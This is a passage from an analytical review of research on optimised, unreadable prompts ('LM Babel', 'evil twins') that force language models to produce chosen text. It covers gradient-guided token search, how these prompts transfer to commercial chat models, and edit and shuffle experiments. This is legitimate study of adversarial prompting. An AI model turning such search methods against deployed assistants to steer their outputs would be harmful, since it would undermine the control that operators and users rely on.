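Cherepanova and Zou also used strings of random tokens as targets, and the search succeeded for fewer than 3% of them. This is hard to explain if the prompts belong to a code that can spell out any message, because there are far more 20-token prompts than 10-token targets, enough to cover random strings as well as sentences.

The low rate makes more sense if the prompts steer a model toward text that is already likely. One target was "Marouane Chamakh is a former professional footballer who played as a forward." The prompt has to make the model produce the right name and subject, but a word like "footballer" is already quite likely after "former professional", and each correct word makes the next one more likely. Earlier tokens in a random string don't help in this way, so the prompt has to force every token. Suppose it can force any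 given token 80% of the time. A 15-token sentence that needs only four forced tokens would come out right 41% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a random string of the same length.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) found in *What's the Magic Word?* that prompts of four tokens or fewer could make some of a model's least likely next tokens the most likely. A random sequence of tokens is harder to force because the same prompt has to produce many unlikely tokens in a row.

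Other experiments also suggest that likely text is easier to produce. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked for prompts shorter than the text they produce. With the Pythia family of open models, they found none for 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, or for sentences from news articles published after the models were trained. On Pythia-1.4B, they found such prompts for almost half of a set of famous quotes and for some Wikipedia sentences. These short prompts probably work by retrieving text that the model has memorised. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that an optimised prompt of unlimited length can produce any output, so random text may only need longer prompts or a better search.

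The same pattern appears with a single next token. *Distribution Prompting* (Wang, Zhu and Shi, 2025) searched for prompts that produce a chosen set of next-token probabilities. The prompts it found came closer to sets that language models had produced than to random sets.

Cherepanova and Zou got more direct evidence by keeping the target texts the same and changing the model. They searched for prompts that would produce 60 short texts about Harry Potter. They succeeded for 66% of the texts on LLaMA2-7B, but only 36% on a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books. That training had made the texts less likely, but it may also have made the model less responsive to gibberish in general.

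Likelihood is probably not the whole explanation. Headlines and emails were less predictable than Wikipedia sentences on average, and the search succeeded less often with them, but Cherepanova and Zou saw no clear trend between predictability and success across individual sentences.

They also compared the gibberish with a plain request, "Repeat this sentence:", followed by the target. For Wikipedia sentences on LLaMA2-7B, the target's tokens had an average probability of about 55% after the gibberish and 15% after the request. (These are geometric averages calculated from the published losses.) On Vicuna-7B, the request did better, with 91% against 77%. The gibberish may have done better on LLaMA because of how the model starts its replies, rather than because gibberish is clearer to it than English. LLaMA-2-Chat often begins with a phrase like "Sure! Here's", which makes the target an unlikely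 opening, while the search favored prompts that made the model start with the target immediately.

### Signs of structure

The prompts are partly readable. The one for Hennepin Avenue contains "wiki", "Road in" and "Minnesota" among brackets and bits of foreign words. Another, for a headline about a missing 39-year-old woman in Regina, contains "thirty nin woman", "Regina polic" and "Police searching". Someone who saw only this prompt could guess much of the headline.

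On average, a 20-token prompt shared about two tokens with its target. Prompts that shared more were not significantly more successful. But this count probably understates the overlap in meaning, since "thirty nin" shares no token with "39", and "expectation" may not match "expectations". Some prompts seem to work as garbled versions of the target that the model rewrites as a proper sentence.

Prompts for Wikipedia sentences also often contained "wiki", "Wikipedia" or "ipedia", although none of the targets did. Some prompts for headlines contained "news" or "title". These recurring tokens are the closest thing to a vocabulary in LM Babel, because they seem to have the same effect in different prompts. But they are poor evidence for a secret vocabulary, because that effect follows from their ordinary use. Pages that mention Wikipedia, for example, tend to contain sentences in the style of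 an encyclopedia.

To look for less obvious patterns, Cherepanova and Zou measured conditional entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a token when the token before it is known. Suppose half of the pairs in a text start with "new" and half with "the". If "york" always follows "new", there is no uncertainty, so the entropy after "new" is 0 bits. If four different words follow "the" equally often, the entropy after "the" is 2 bits, because log₂ 4 = 2. The conditional entropy of the text is the average of the two, 1 bit. The general formula is

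H(Y|X) = −sum over all pairs (x, y) of p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / p(x)]

where p(x, y) is the share of pairs that consist of x followed by y, and p(x) is the share that start with x.

For LLaMA2-7B, the conditional entropy was 13.08 for LM Babel, 13.35 for random strings and 12.06 for natural prompts. This puts LM Babel about a fifth of the way from random strings to natural prompts. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that LM Babel has some order.

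That order need not resemble grammar, because conditional entropy also falls when some tokens are more common than others. If tokens are drawn at random from a bag with nine copies of "wiki" for every copy of "edit", the conditional entropy is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for equal numbers, even though their order is random. Some tokens, including "wiki", are especially common in LM Babel, and some prompts still contain runs of exclamation marks that may be left over from the start of the search. Shuffling all the tokens across the prompts and measuring again would show how much of the difference comes from their order.

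The values also depend on how much text the researchers had. These models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so random text should have a conditional entropy of about 15 bits (log₂ 32,000). The measured value for random strings was lower, at 13.35 bits, probably because the sample was too small for an accurate estimate.

LLaMA2-7B's internal vectors for LM Babel formed a separate cluster from those for random strings and natural prompts. Prompts from AutoPrompt fell into the same cluster as LM Babel, even though AutoPrompt succeeded for only 15% of Wikipedia sentences on this model, compared with 40% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. This suggests that the prompts are not just random tokens, but it doesn't show what they have in common.

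### Most prompts break after one edit

Cherepanova and Zou then took the successful prompts and removed, replaced or reordered tokens at random, with five trials for each kind of edit. On the 7B models, removing or replacing a single token broke over 70% of the prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Reordering did slightly less damage, but moving four or more tokens still broke over 95%. (In their introduction, they give a slightly different figure for removing one token, saying that the success rate drops below 20%, which would mean that over 80% of the prompts broke.)

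Removing all the punctuation broke 97% of the prompts. Many of the prompts, especially those for LLaMA2, are full of brackets, slashes and quotation marks, so this usually deletes several tokens at once, and changing any two tokens was enough to break nine prompts in ten. The result therefore doesn't show that punctuation has a special role. Deleting the same number of other tokens from each prompt would have helped test that.

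### Does fragility count against a language?

People can usually understand a sentence with a word missing, because ordinary language repeats much of its information. If LM Babel had the same redundancy, we would expect its prompts to still work after more edits. But the test measured whether the model wrote exactly the same sentence, a much stricter standard than whether the prompt kept its meaning.

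One unsuccessful prompt still conveyed most of its target sentence, which was that *Moskva* is the second and final studio album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. Vicuna-7B wrote nearly the same sentence but named the post-hardcore band Glintshake instead. Even the published list of successes includes a near miss, where the target was "Let me know if you have questions" and the model wrote "any questions".

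Cherepanova and Zou also counted replies that a separate model rated as very similar to the target. This looser standard raised the success rate for Wikipedia sentences from 66% to 80% on Vicuna-7B and from 40% to 51% on LLaMA2-7B. Most replies were either identical to the target or clearly different, so near misses account for only some of the failures. Cherepanova and Zou did not report this measure for the edited prompts, so we can't tell how many of those still produced roughly the right sentence.

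Research on memorised text shows that counting only exact matches can miss many near matches. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave the model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages from its training data. The model's most likely continuation matched the original exactly for 0.61% of passages. That share rose to 1.62% when they allowed up to five token edits.

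A pass-or-fail test can also make a small change look like a complete failure. If the right token has a probability of 41% and its closest rival 40%, a tiny shift is enough to change the output, and the rest of the sentence may then change too. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* when they put a related or unrelated document before passages from web pages. Continuations whose probability was near the researchers' cut-off often crossed it, while those far from it almost never did. If many LM Babel prompts only just succeed, a single edit could make them fail while leaving most of their effect intact. Measuring how far each edit lowered the target's probability would show whether this happened.

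The other problem is that Cherepanova and Zou did not make the same edits to natural prompts. Their own request, "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target, might well have done badly. Most of its tokens belong to the target, so deleting one at random would usually leave the target with a word or part of a word missing. A model that correctly followed the request would repeat the damaged sentence and fail the exact-match test.

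Ordinary English can also lose its exact effect after one edit. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) took 50-token openings that made a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, recite the next 50 tokens of its training text exactly. They then replaced one token of the opening at a time. In one case, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the opening, made the model depart from the original text 45 tokens earlier. The new continuations were mostly still grammatical and meaningful. We can't tell from this experiment whether ordinary English loses its exact effect as often as LM Babel does.

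Rakotonirina and colleagues later compared optimised and natural prompts directly and found that some edits affect both in similar ways. Melamed and colleagues found that replacing tokens harms optimised prompts more than natural ones. They also searched for prompts that reproduce a distribution of answers instead of one chosen sentence, which removed the need for an exact match.

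## Evil twins: unreadable prompts that imitate ordinary ones

Melamed and colleagues looked for prompts that would reproduce the whole range of answers a model might give to an ordinary prompt, rather than one exact sentence. They called the resulting gibberish prompts evil twins, "twins" because they mimic a normal prompt and "evil" because people can't read them. They posted the first version of this work in 2023 and published it at a conference in November 2024.

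Each twin comes with the English sentence it is supposed to match, so we can check it as we would check a translation.

### Matching a hundred answers

For the main experiment, Melamed and colleagues took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of requests such as "Name two ways to aerate soil." For each instruction, they sampled 100 answers from Vicuna-7B, one of the chat models that Cherepanova and Zou used. They then used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to look for a string of tokens that made those 100 answers as likely as possible.

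This amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the original prompt's answers to the new prompt's answers, for the following reasons:

1. The researchers estimate the KL divergence by averaging log P(answer | original) − log P(answer | new) over the 100 sampled answers.
2. The first term, log P(answer | original), stays the same whatever new prompt the search tries. It can't affect which new prompt comes out best, so the search can drop it.
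3. What remains is minus the average of log P(answer | new). Making this as small as possible means making the sampled answers as likely as possible.

Suppose a model gives only two answers to the original prompt, A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, and a sample of four answers contains three As and one B. If a new prompt produces A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, the probability of this sample is 0.6³ × 0.4 = 0.086. If another produces them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.073. The search ranks the first prompt higher, and that prompt also has the lower KL divergence (0.05, compared with 0.09). A prompt that always produced A would rank lowest, because it would give the sample a probability of zero.

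The search needs only the answers, because it drops the term that contains the original prompt. But with few answers, it may fit chance features of the sample. In a test with soft prompts on Pythia-1.4B, sampling more answers improved the match to one original prompt.

### What the star-formation scores mean

For the instruction "Describe the star formation process.", the search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a KL divergence of 4.4. Melamed and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to guess the prompt from the 100 answers. Its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", was a much worse match by this measure, with a divergence of 16.3.

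The full results contain more attempts at the same instruction:

| Prompt | Where it came from | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| What is the star formation process? | GPT-4's guess | 0.7 |
| D CreensiveSeqarfuce describing star* formed monde | search with a penalty for improbable prompts | 3.5 |
| Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | search that started from a GPT-4 guess | 4.4 |
| stronom hoofnaragotequectionroduction simaterial formed | search that started from arbitrary tokens | 5.3 |
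| Describe the process by which a star is formed. | GPT-4's guess | 13.2 |
| What leads to the creation of new stars? | GPT-4's guess | 16.3 |

The best match is a readable question. Melamed and colleagues asked GPT-4 for five guesses and picked one at random for each version of the search. The example they featured happened to use a poor guess.

The guess that scored 13.2 means the same as the original, so the score must depend on more than meaning. KL divergence compares the probabilities of whole answers, word for word. A chat model often repeats part of the request in its first sentence, so a paraphrase may change that sentence and make the original answers far less likely, even if the explanation is just as good. The paraphrase "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5." also scores 4.7 against "Calculate 7 times 5.", which puts it slightly further from its original than the star gibberish is from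 its own.

In the star example, the scores show that the gibberish makes a particular set of answers more likely than the question does. Vicuna might explain star formation equally well after either prompt. Rakotonirina and colleagues read too much into the scores. They say models are more likely to provide information about star formation when given the gibberish than when given the question, and they take this as a sign that we still don't understand something fundamental about how models process language.

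The scores add up over a whole answer, so a large score can reflect a small change per token. Assuming natural logarithms, the twin's KL divergence of 4.4 means that a typical answer to the original prompt is about 80 times less likely after the twin (e^4.4 ≈ 81). With GPT-4's question, which scores 16.3, it is about 12 million times less likely. If the answers were 100 tokens long, the average token would lose about 4% of its probability with the twin and 15% with GPT-4's question.

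According to the paper's abstract, the twins "provably elicit similar behavior". One reason the researchers give for using KL divergence is Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two prompts can differ in the probability they give to any set of answers:

largest difference ≤ √(KL / 2)

For a KL divergence of 4.4, the limit is 1.48. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the inequality guarantees nothing here. It is useful only for divergences below 2, which some of the twins have but many don't.

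### Familiar words and a head start

Many twins keep the important words of the original. The twin for the soil instruction is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which contains "aerate soil" and "ways". "Két" is Hungarian for "two", so someone who knew Hungarian could more or less read it. For "Calculate 7 times 5.", a search that started from arbitrary tokens found a string containing "Seven", "times" and "fünf", the German for "five". Like Millière's made-up words, these strings mix pieces of several languages.

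Some of this English was there from the start, because the most successful searches began with one of GPT-4's guesses and swapped its tokens one at a time. The result was a closer match than GPT-4's guess for 92% of the original prompts. Searches that began with arbitrary tokens beat GPT-4 on only 54%, which is no clear advantage.

Sometimes the garbling adds little. For a request about what to pack for a hike, GPT-4's guess, "Tell me what to bring on a two-day hiking trip.", scored 4.8. The search changed this to "Ste me what to bring mu po two-day hiking trip mult" and lowered the score to 3.4. For the problem 7 times 5, the search found no improvement and returned GPT-4's sentence unchanged.

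GPT-4 is also a weak baseline for this comparison. It made its guesses without access to their scores, while the search scored many candidates. Some of its guesses also asked for something different from the original prompt. "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" leaves out the request for two ways and scored 19.4. For "Write a review for a book of your choice", GPT-4 suggested a review of *The Master and Margarita*, which scored 26.5, while a piece of gibberish ending in "book review" scored 3.6. A fairer test would give GPT-4 the scores and let it revise its guesses, or use the best of many guesses.

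The comparison shows that an unreadable prompt can match an ordinary one quite closely, but not that gibberish can match it better than any readable prompt could, which we know is false for star formation.

A prompt can have several different twins, so no single twin is its translation. The three gibberish prompts for star formation have similar scores but very little text in common. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) examines this with much simpler models, which predict sequences of zeros and ones, so researchers can score every possible prompt up to a given length. Many prompts had almost the same KL divergence as the best one, and allowing longer prompts produced more of them. If real models behave the same way, we should expect different starting points to lead to different twins.

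### Trying to make the twins readable

Melamed and colleagues tried two ways to make the twins more readable. The first was a fluency penalty, like the one Shi and colleagues used. It adds −γ × log P(prompt) to the loss, where γ sets the weight given to the prompt's probability. (The paper prints a plus sign before γ, which would reward improbable prompts, but its results fit a minus sign.) With γ at 0.05, the twins contained fewer strange tokens, but the search without the penalty found a closer match for 70% of the original prompts.

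The second was to remove about 15,000 of the tokenizer's 32,000 tokens, keeping only those that occurred in a collection of English text. This didn't significantly improve the match, but it didn't make it worse either, and the restricted search did better on 56% of the originals. If the twins relied on a vocabulary of foreign scripts and special characters, removing these should have made the match worse. The new prompts were still garbled, because English word fragments can also form gibberish. For example, "Fif Ot sources of air pollifiers" scored 1.9 as a twin of "Name five common sources of air pollution".

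These comparisons are rough because each version of the search could start from a different GPT-4 guess. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", the search with the fluency penalty started from a guess that scored 6.3 and ended at 0.7. The ordinary search started from a guess that scored 28.3 and ended at 4.4, so the difference in final scores can't be attributed to the penalty.

A penalty can preserve readable text much more easily than it can create it, so its effect also depends on the starting point. Nando Tezoh and colleagues, whose penalty was equivalent to a γ of 1, got gibberish when their gradient-guided search started from random tokens. When it started from a readable question, the results were far more fluent, but the model was less confident in the answer than with the real question.

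### Transfer to other chat models

Melamed and colleagues then gave 100 of the Vicuna twins, all from searches that started with GPT-4's guesses, to other models. GPT-4 compared each response with the original prompt and rated it 1 if it didn't answer the prompt at all, 2 if it got the general idea and 3 if it answered faithfully. Some of the results were:

| Model that answered | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 |
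|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 17 | 8 | 75 |
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 7 | 22 | 71 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 5 | 24 | 71 |
| Mistral-small | 21 | 12 | 67 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 31 | 6 | 63 |
| GPT-4 | 31 | 7 | 62 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38 | 8 | 54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59 | 5 | 36 |

With 100 prompts, each share has a margin of error of up to about ten points, so small differences between shares mean little. The overall result is still striking because most of these models were not used in the search, yet they gave top-rated answers to more than half of the twins.

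But it is weak evidence of a shared secret language. The search adjusted every twin to Vicuna-7B's weights, so anything private in the twins should work best on that model, yet Gemini Pro did about as well. This makes more sense if both models were responding to the familiar words and Gemini Pro was good at guessing what a garbled request meant.

Melamed and colleagues did not run a keyword-only control, which would test this explanation. They could have given the same models only the recognisable words from each twin, such as "aerate soil két ways", and had GPT-4 rate the answers. If the keywords did as well as the full twins, the rest of each string would be irrelevant to transfer. The twins that started from arbitrary tokens would also have been a harder test, because they had no English sentence to take words from. The published list of twins includes a few ordinary sentences, like the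 one about 7 multiplied by 5, which any chat model can answer.

The judge's ratings were a looser test than the search objective, which was to match a whole distribution of answers. A response needs only to answer the original prompt to get a 3, so any reasonable account of how stars form would do, even one that Vicuna would almost never write. The scale also gives different failures the same score. A model that recognised the topic but asked what the user meant would probably get a 1, just like a model that wrote about something else. This may partly explain Claude 3 Haiku's low score, but the ratings alone can't confirm it. GPT-4 also rated its own answers along with the other models', and there were no human ratings for comparison.

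### From large models to small ones, and back

To study the effect of size, Melamed and colleagues made twins for seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models learned from the same text in the same order, so size is almost the only difference between them. The original prompts were 100 sentences from HellaSwag, a dataset of everyday situations for a model to continue, and every search began with arbitrary tokens. The researchers concluded that twins transfer very well from large models to small ones, but less well from small to large.

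Deng and colleagues had found the opposite with RLPrompt. Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams judged success. Both compared a prompt's score on the new model with its score on the model it came from. But larger models classify film reviews better with most prompts, so accuracy tends to rise when a prompt moves to a larger model. KL divergence also tends to rise with model size, but a higher KL divergence is a worse score. Even when each Pythia model was tested with its own twins, the average KL divergence rose from 13.29 for the smallest model to 19.72 for the largest, perhaps because larger models make more confident predictions and are harder to match.

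It is more informative to compare a transferred prompt with the prompts found on the new model itself:

| Transfer | Score on the original model | Score on the new model | New model's own prompts | Loss compared with its own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilRoBERTa to RoBERTa-large (accuracy) | 78.5 | 77.2 | 90.7 | 13.5 |
| RoBERTa-large to distilRoBERTa (accuracy) | 90.7 | 76.8 | 78.5 | 1.7 |
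| Pythia 70M to 6.9B (KL divergence) | 13.29 | 28.45 | 19.72 | 8.73 |
| Pythia 6.9B to 70M (KL divergence) | 19.72 | 17.96 | 13.29 | 4.67 |
| Pythia 1B to 6.9B (KL divergence) | 18.06 | 21.57 | 19.72 | 1.85 |
| Pythia 6.9B to 1B (KL divergence) | 19.72 | 22.71 | 18.06 | 4.65 |

Measured this way, both studies find that prompts lose less when moved from the largest model to the smallest than the other way. But in all six pairs of Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, prompts lose less when moved to the larger model. Similarly, in RLPrompt, prompts lost 0.8 points when moved from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large and 3.6 points when moved the other way. Neither study supports a general rule that prompts transfer better in one direction. The safest conclusion is that very small models are poor choices for finding prompts that will work on much larger ones.

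The tasks differ in other ways that could matter. To classify a review, a model only has to give the right label a higher probability than the wrong one, and one word like "Absolutely" can help. A twin has to reproduce the probabilities of whole continuations, where small errors add up. The Pythia twins also imitated their original prompts much less closely than the best Vicuna twins did, with average scores of 13 to 21 even on their own models. Without scores for unrelated prompts, it's hard to tell how well the twins still imitated the originals after a transfer.

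### Shuffling the tokens

Ishibashi and colleagues had compared shuffled AutoPrompt strings with three shuffled punctuation marks. Melamed and colleagues used a better comparison, since they shuffled each twin and its own original. They measured how far each shuffled prompt's answers were from the answers to the same prompt in its normal order, and repeated this with different shuffles. The table shows how often the ordinary prompt was the more sensitive of the two:

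| Model | Search started from | Pairs in which the ordinary prompt was more sensitive (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all seven sizes | arbitrary tokens | 100 | 95–100 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-4's guess | 97 | 92–99 |
| Gemma-2B | GPT-4's guess | 84 | 74–89 |
| Gemma-2B | arbitrary tokens | 63 | 52–71 |
| Vicuna-7B | arbitrary tokens | 52 | 42–62 |
| Vicuna-7B | GPT-4's guess | 39 | 29–48 |
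| Mistral-7B | GPT-4's guess | 25 | 17–33 |

For the Vicuna twins that started from GPT-4's guesses, the whole interval is below 50%, so these twins were somewhat more sensitive to order than the ordinary prompts were. Melamed and colleagues report no significant difference for Vicuna, which is right only for the twins that started from arbitrary tokens.

On Pythia and Phi-2, shuffling affected the twins much less than it affected ordinary English prompts, as it would if the twins worked as loose collections of keywords. But Pythia's twins were poor matches, which suggests another explanation. If a string has only a weak influence on the answers, shuffling can't reduce that influence as much as it can for an ordinary sentence. On Mistral, the twins depended on order more than English did, but something can depend on order without having a grammar, as a safe's combination does.

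Factors other than design may also contribute to the differences between model families. Pythia and Phi-2, unlike the other three, had no special training to follow instructions. The effect of the starting point also varied by model. Starting from GPT-4's guess made Gemma's twins less sensitive relative to ordinary prompts, and Vicuna's more sensitive.

### Replacing tokens one at a time

The twins look as if only a few keywords affect the model's answers and the rest is padding. Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing each of the first six tokens in turn with a special token for unknown text and measuring how much the answers changed. If most of the tokens were padding, most replacements should have made no difference.

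Replacing tokens generally changed the answers more for twins than for ordinary prompts. This was especially clear on Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, where replacing almost any token in a twin changed the answers at least slightly. The researchers concluded that even the strange-looking tokens are important.

This is good evidence that the tokens affect the answers, but it doesn't show that they mean anything. An English request often has enough redundancy to survive the loss of a word, but nothing in the search favored twins with the same redundancy. Replacing a token also inserts one that rarely or never appears in normal text, which may cause some of the damage. Rakotonirina and colleagues later tried thousands of different replacements and found that many tokens could be swapped without changing the output.

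The test also stopped at the sixth token, so it often missed the end of the prompt. In their 2025 follow-up, Melamed and colleagues deleted tokens at every position. For a twin of "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website.", deleting the closing punctuation "?)." changed the answers most, with a KL divergence of 3.68. Deleting "URL" gave 2.65, and no other token scored above 0.77. In the original sentence, deleting the final full stop also had the largest effect, at 4.00.

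## What the tokens do and how models process them

The 2024 essay *No Such Thing as a General Learner* makes the strongest version of the secret-language claim, that models learn an "impossible" language along with English. The term comes from linguistics. Human grammars depend on sentence structure. For example, to turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" because it belongs to the main clause. In an impossible language, a rule might depend only on counting, such as putting "not" after the third word of every sentence. The essay describes a 1993 experiment in which researchers tried to teach an invented language with impossible features to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages. Neither he nor the control groups learned the rules that ignored structure.

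The essay doesn't identify any rules that nonsense prompts follow. It also discusses a 2024 experiment that makes a secret language less likely. Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on English scrambled to varying degrees, and the models learned natural grammar more easily than impossible grammar. It would be odd if such models learned an impossible language from ordinary English text.

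If models process unreadable prompts as a separate language, edits should affect these prompts differently from English ones, and models might also use different parts of the network to process them. Researchers have tested both ideas.

### Deleting tokens one at a time

Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the most detailed editing experiment. They took unfinished sentences from Wikipedia and had Pythia-6.9B, a model from 2023, complete them. They discarded sentences that the model completed much as Wikipedia did, since it might have memorised those. For each remaining sentence, they used their variant of Greedy Coordinate Gradient to search for a ten-token prompt that would make the model write exactly the same continuation. They found 208 pairs, each with an ordinary prompt and an unreadable one that produced the same output. The ordinary prompts averaged 39 tokens.

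One ordinary prompt ended with "Robert Humanick of Slant Magazine wrote," and an opening quotation mark. The model continued, "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The unreadable prompt for the same sentence included "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics" and also ended with an opening quotation mark.

To find out which tokens the model needed, they deleted tokens one at a time, keeping each deletion that left the continuation unchanged, until any further deletion would change it. This shortened 73.2% of the unreadable prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens, or about a fifth of all the tokens. In the film example, the model needed "critics" and the quotation mark but not "proper" or "SP 184".

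The spare tokens are probably a by-product of the search, which always returns ten tokens. If eight are enough, the other two can be anything that does no harm. Some of the strangest-looking tokens therefore do nothing. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-linguistic tokens made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens, but only 24.1% of those that remained.

### The last token

The last token was almost never spare. It often leads naturally into the continuation, as the quotation mark does. A prompt about autoimmune disease ended in "they", and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues". Another ended in "metropolitan", and the next word was "area".

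Rakotonirina and colleagues checked this pattern by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in the Pile, Pythia's training text. Most pairs inside the unreadable prompts never occur there. But pairs made up of a prompt's last token and the continuation's first token were about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

A language model computes a vector at every position, but it predicts the next token from the vector at the last position alone. Earlier tokens affect the prediction only by helping to shape that vector, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. The last token's importance fits the older AutoPrompt results, in which prompts ended in phrases like "marketed by" and failed when researchers deleted the final word.

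The model also gives special weight to the last position when it processes English, so this rule is a feature of the model and not evidence of a second language inside it, even though it resembles the counting rules of an impossible language.

### Fillers and keywords

Rakotonirina and colleagues then took the shortened prompts and replaced each token, one at a time, with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation exactly the same. The average token had 303 such substitutes, but half had 15 or fewer. The last token was again the exception, because almost any replacement there ruined the continuation.

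They call tokens with many substitutes fillers. After the prompt "tables Its 590 chapel wide Rosadian", the model wrote "marble floor is the largest in the world", and it wrote the same when "app" replaced "tables". The substitutes for a filler often have nothing in common with it or with each other. They include digits, word fragments and surnames like Smith and Brown.

Deleting a filler token changes the output, so the token isn't spare, even though replacing it with another token has little effect. The reason for this difference is unclear. It may be partly that deleting a token from the middle of a prompt brings its neighbours together, while replacing it keeps them apart.

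Keywords have few substitutes, and these are usually related in meaning. "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". Some matches were looser, such as "then" for "before". The effect of a keyword is easy to see in this prompt:

*stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides*

The model continued with "to sell it to pay off her debts". When a pair of brackets replaced "creditors", the model wrote that Anne decided "to take a break from her work and go for a walk". The prompt reads like notes for a story, and someone who saw only the prompt could make a fair guess at how the sentence ends.

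The researchers also tested whether people can tell which tokens matter. All four of them marked the tokens in the prompts that looked important. Those tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 35 for the rest. (The main text of the paper gives 15 for the rest, but that is the median for all tokens, so the 35 in the detailed results is probably right.) On a sample of 50 tokens, at least three of the four agreed 89.8% of the time. If they had labelled tokens by tossing coins, at least three would have agreed 62.5% of the time.

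This is weaker evidence of readability than it seems, because the annotators were the paper's own authors and could see the continuation while they labelled the prompt. The word "creditors" obviously matters once we know that the sentence ends with debts. A better test would give outsiders only the prompt and ask them to predict what the model will write.

### Do the parts combine?

Rakotonirina and colleagues tested whether the parts of a prompt combine by picking out replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation. In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". In another, replacing "feather" with "bands" changed "a single bird" to "a single band".

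They measured this tendency with FastText, a program that represents words as vectors, which tend to be similar for words with related meanings. The replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word in the continuation than to the old one in 59% of cases, while the original token was closer to the new word in 48%. If a token's meaning didn't affect which word appeared, both figures should be around 50%. They concluded that the prompts don't work only as indivisible wholes, although their parts combine in a way that looks nothing like the syntax of a natural language.

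The effect is real but small. The result covers only the roughly 3% of replacements that changed a single word. The 48% also means that the original tokens were closer to the original words in only slightly more than half of the cases. Some of the effect may be simple copying, since "band" is just the replacement token in the singular. The Phoenix example is more convincing because the model had to use the fact that Toronto is in Canada. But "Phoenix" and "Toronto" have their usual meanings there, so it is evidence that the model combines English words in a string that isn't English.

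### Shuffling the tokens, and what BLEU measures

The effect of shuffling was measured with BLEU, a score designed for machine translation. It rates how closely a text's wording matches that of a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the reference is "is transferred to the surrounding water." and the new text is "is transferred to the surface of the liquid." This is a real example from the replacement experiment. Counting the full stop as a word, the new text has nine words, and five of them have a match in the reference. ("The" counts only once, because the reference contains only one.) Three of the eight pairs of neighbouring words also match, as do two of the seven runs of three and one of the six runs of four. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root:

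(5/9 × 3/8 × 2/7 × 1/6)^(1/4) = 0.32

So a score of 0.32 can belong to a sentence that means almost the same thing. Shuffling all the tokens of an unreadable prompt gave an average score of only 0.03, and shuffling all but the last token gave 0.06. The order of the earlier tokens therefore matters too. The researchers had expected a much bigger difference between the two scores because they thought the earlier tokens would work as keywords in any order.

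They suggest that shuffling separates tokens that belong together, such as two halves of a word. To check, they took the pairs of neighbouring tokens that occur in the Pile in at least one order. The order in the prompt was the more common one in 60.5% of cases, a mild preference for natural order, since chance would give 50%.

An output can keep its subject and still get a low BLEU score. One replacement changed "the establishment of a police force" to "the appointment of a police magistrate", which scored 0.19, low enough to count as a strong effect. The shuffled prompts may therefore have kept more of their meaning than their BLEU score of 0.03 suggests. The problem is worse for the measurements of LM Babel's fragility, which counted only exact matches.

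### The same edits on ordinary prompts

Rakotonirina and colleagues then made the same edits to the original Wikipedia prompts, a comparison that the LM Babel study lacked.

Ordinary prompts contained even more tokens that could be removed without changing the model's continuation. The researchers could shorten over 99.5% of these prompts, and on average they removed 61% of a prompt's tokens. One prompt ended with "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model continued with "of which would come from the Treasury". It wrote the same continuation after the researchers removed "the Government for".

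The tokens left from an ordinary prompt often looked like a telegram or an unconnected list. Someone who saw only these tokens could easily mistake them for the output of a search algorithm, although they all came from normal sentences and kept their original order.

The 61% isn't directly comparable with the one-fifth for unreadable prompts, because the ordinary prompts were about four times as long and so had more tokens to spare. After shortening, they averaged about 15 tokens, compared with about 8 for the unreadable ones. But in 95% of the ordinary prompts, some of the last ten tokens were also unnecessary, so the spare tokens weren't just distant context at the start.

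The other results matched. The last token of an ordinary prompt was by far the hardest to delete or replace, and the earlier tokens again included both fillers and keywords. Shuffling an ordinary prompt gave an average BLEU of 0.02, or 0.03 when the last token was kept in place.

The same patterns appeared on most of the other models they tried:

| Model | Number of unreadable prompts | Unreadable prompts they could shorten (%) | Ordinary prompts they could shorten (%) | BLEU after shuffling, unreadable | BLEU after shuffling, ordinary |
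|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 60 | 99 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 73 | over 99 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-12B | 129 | 86 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 60 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
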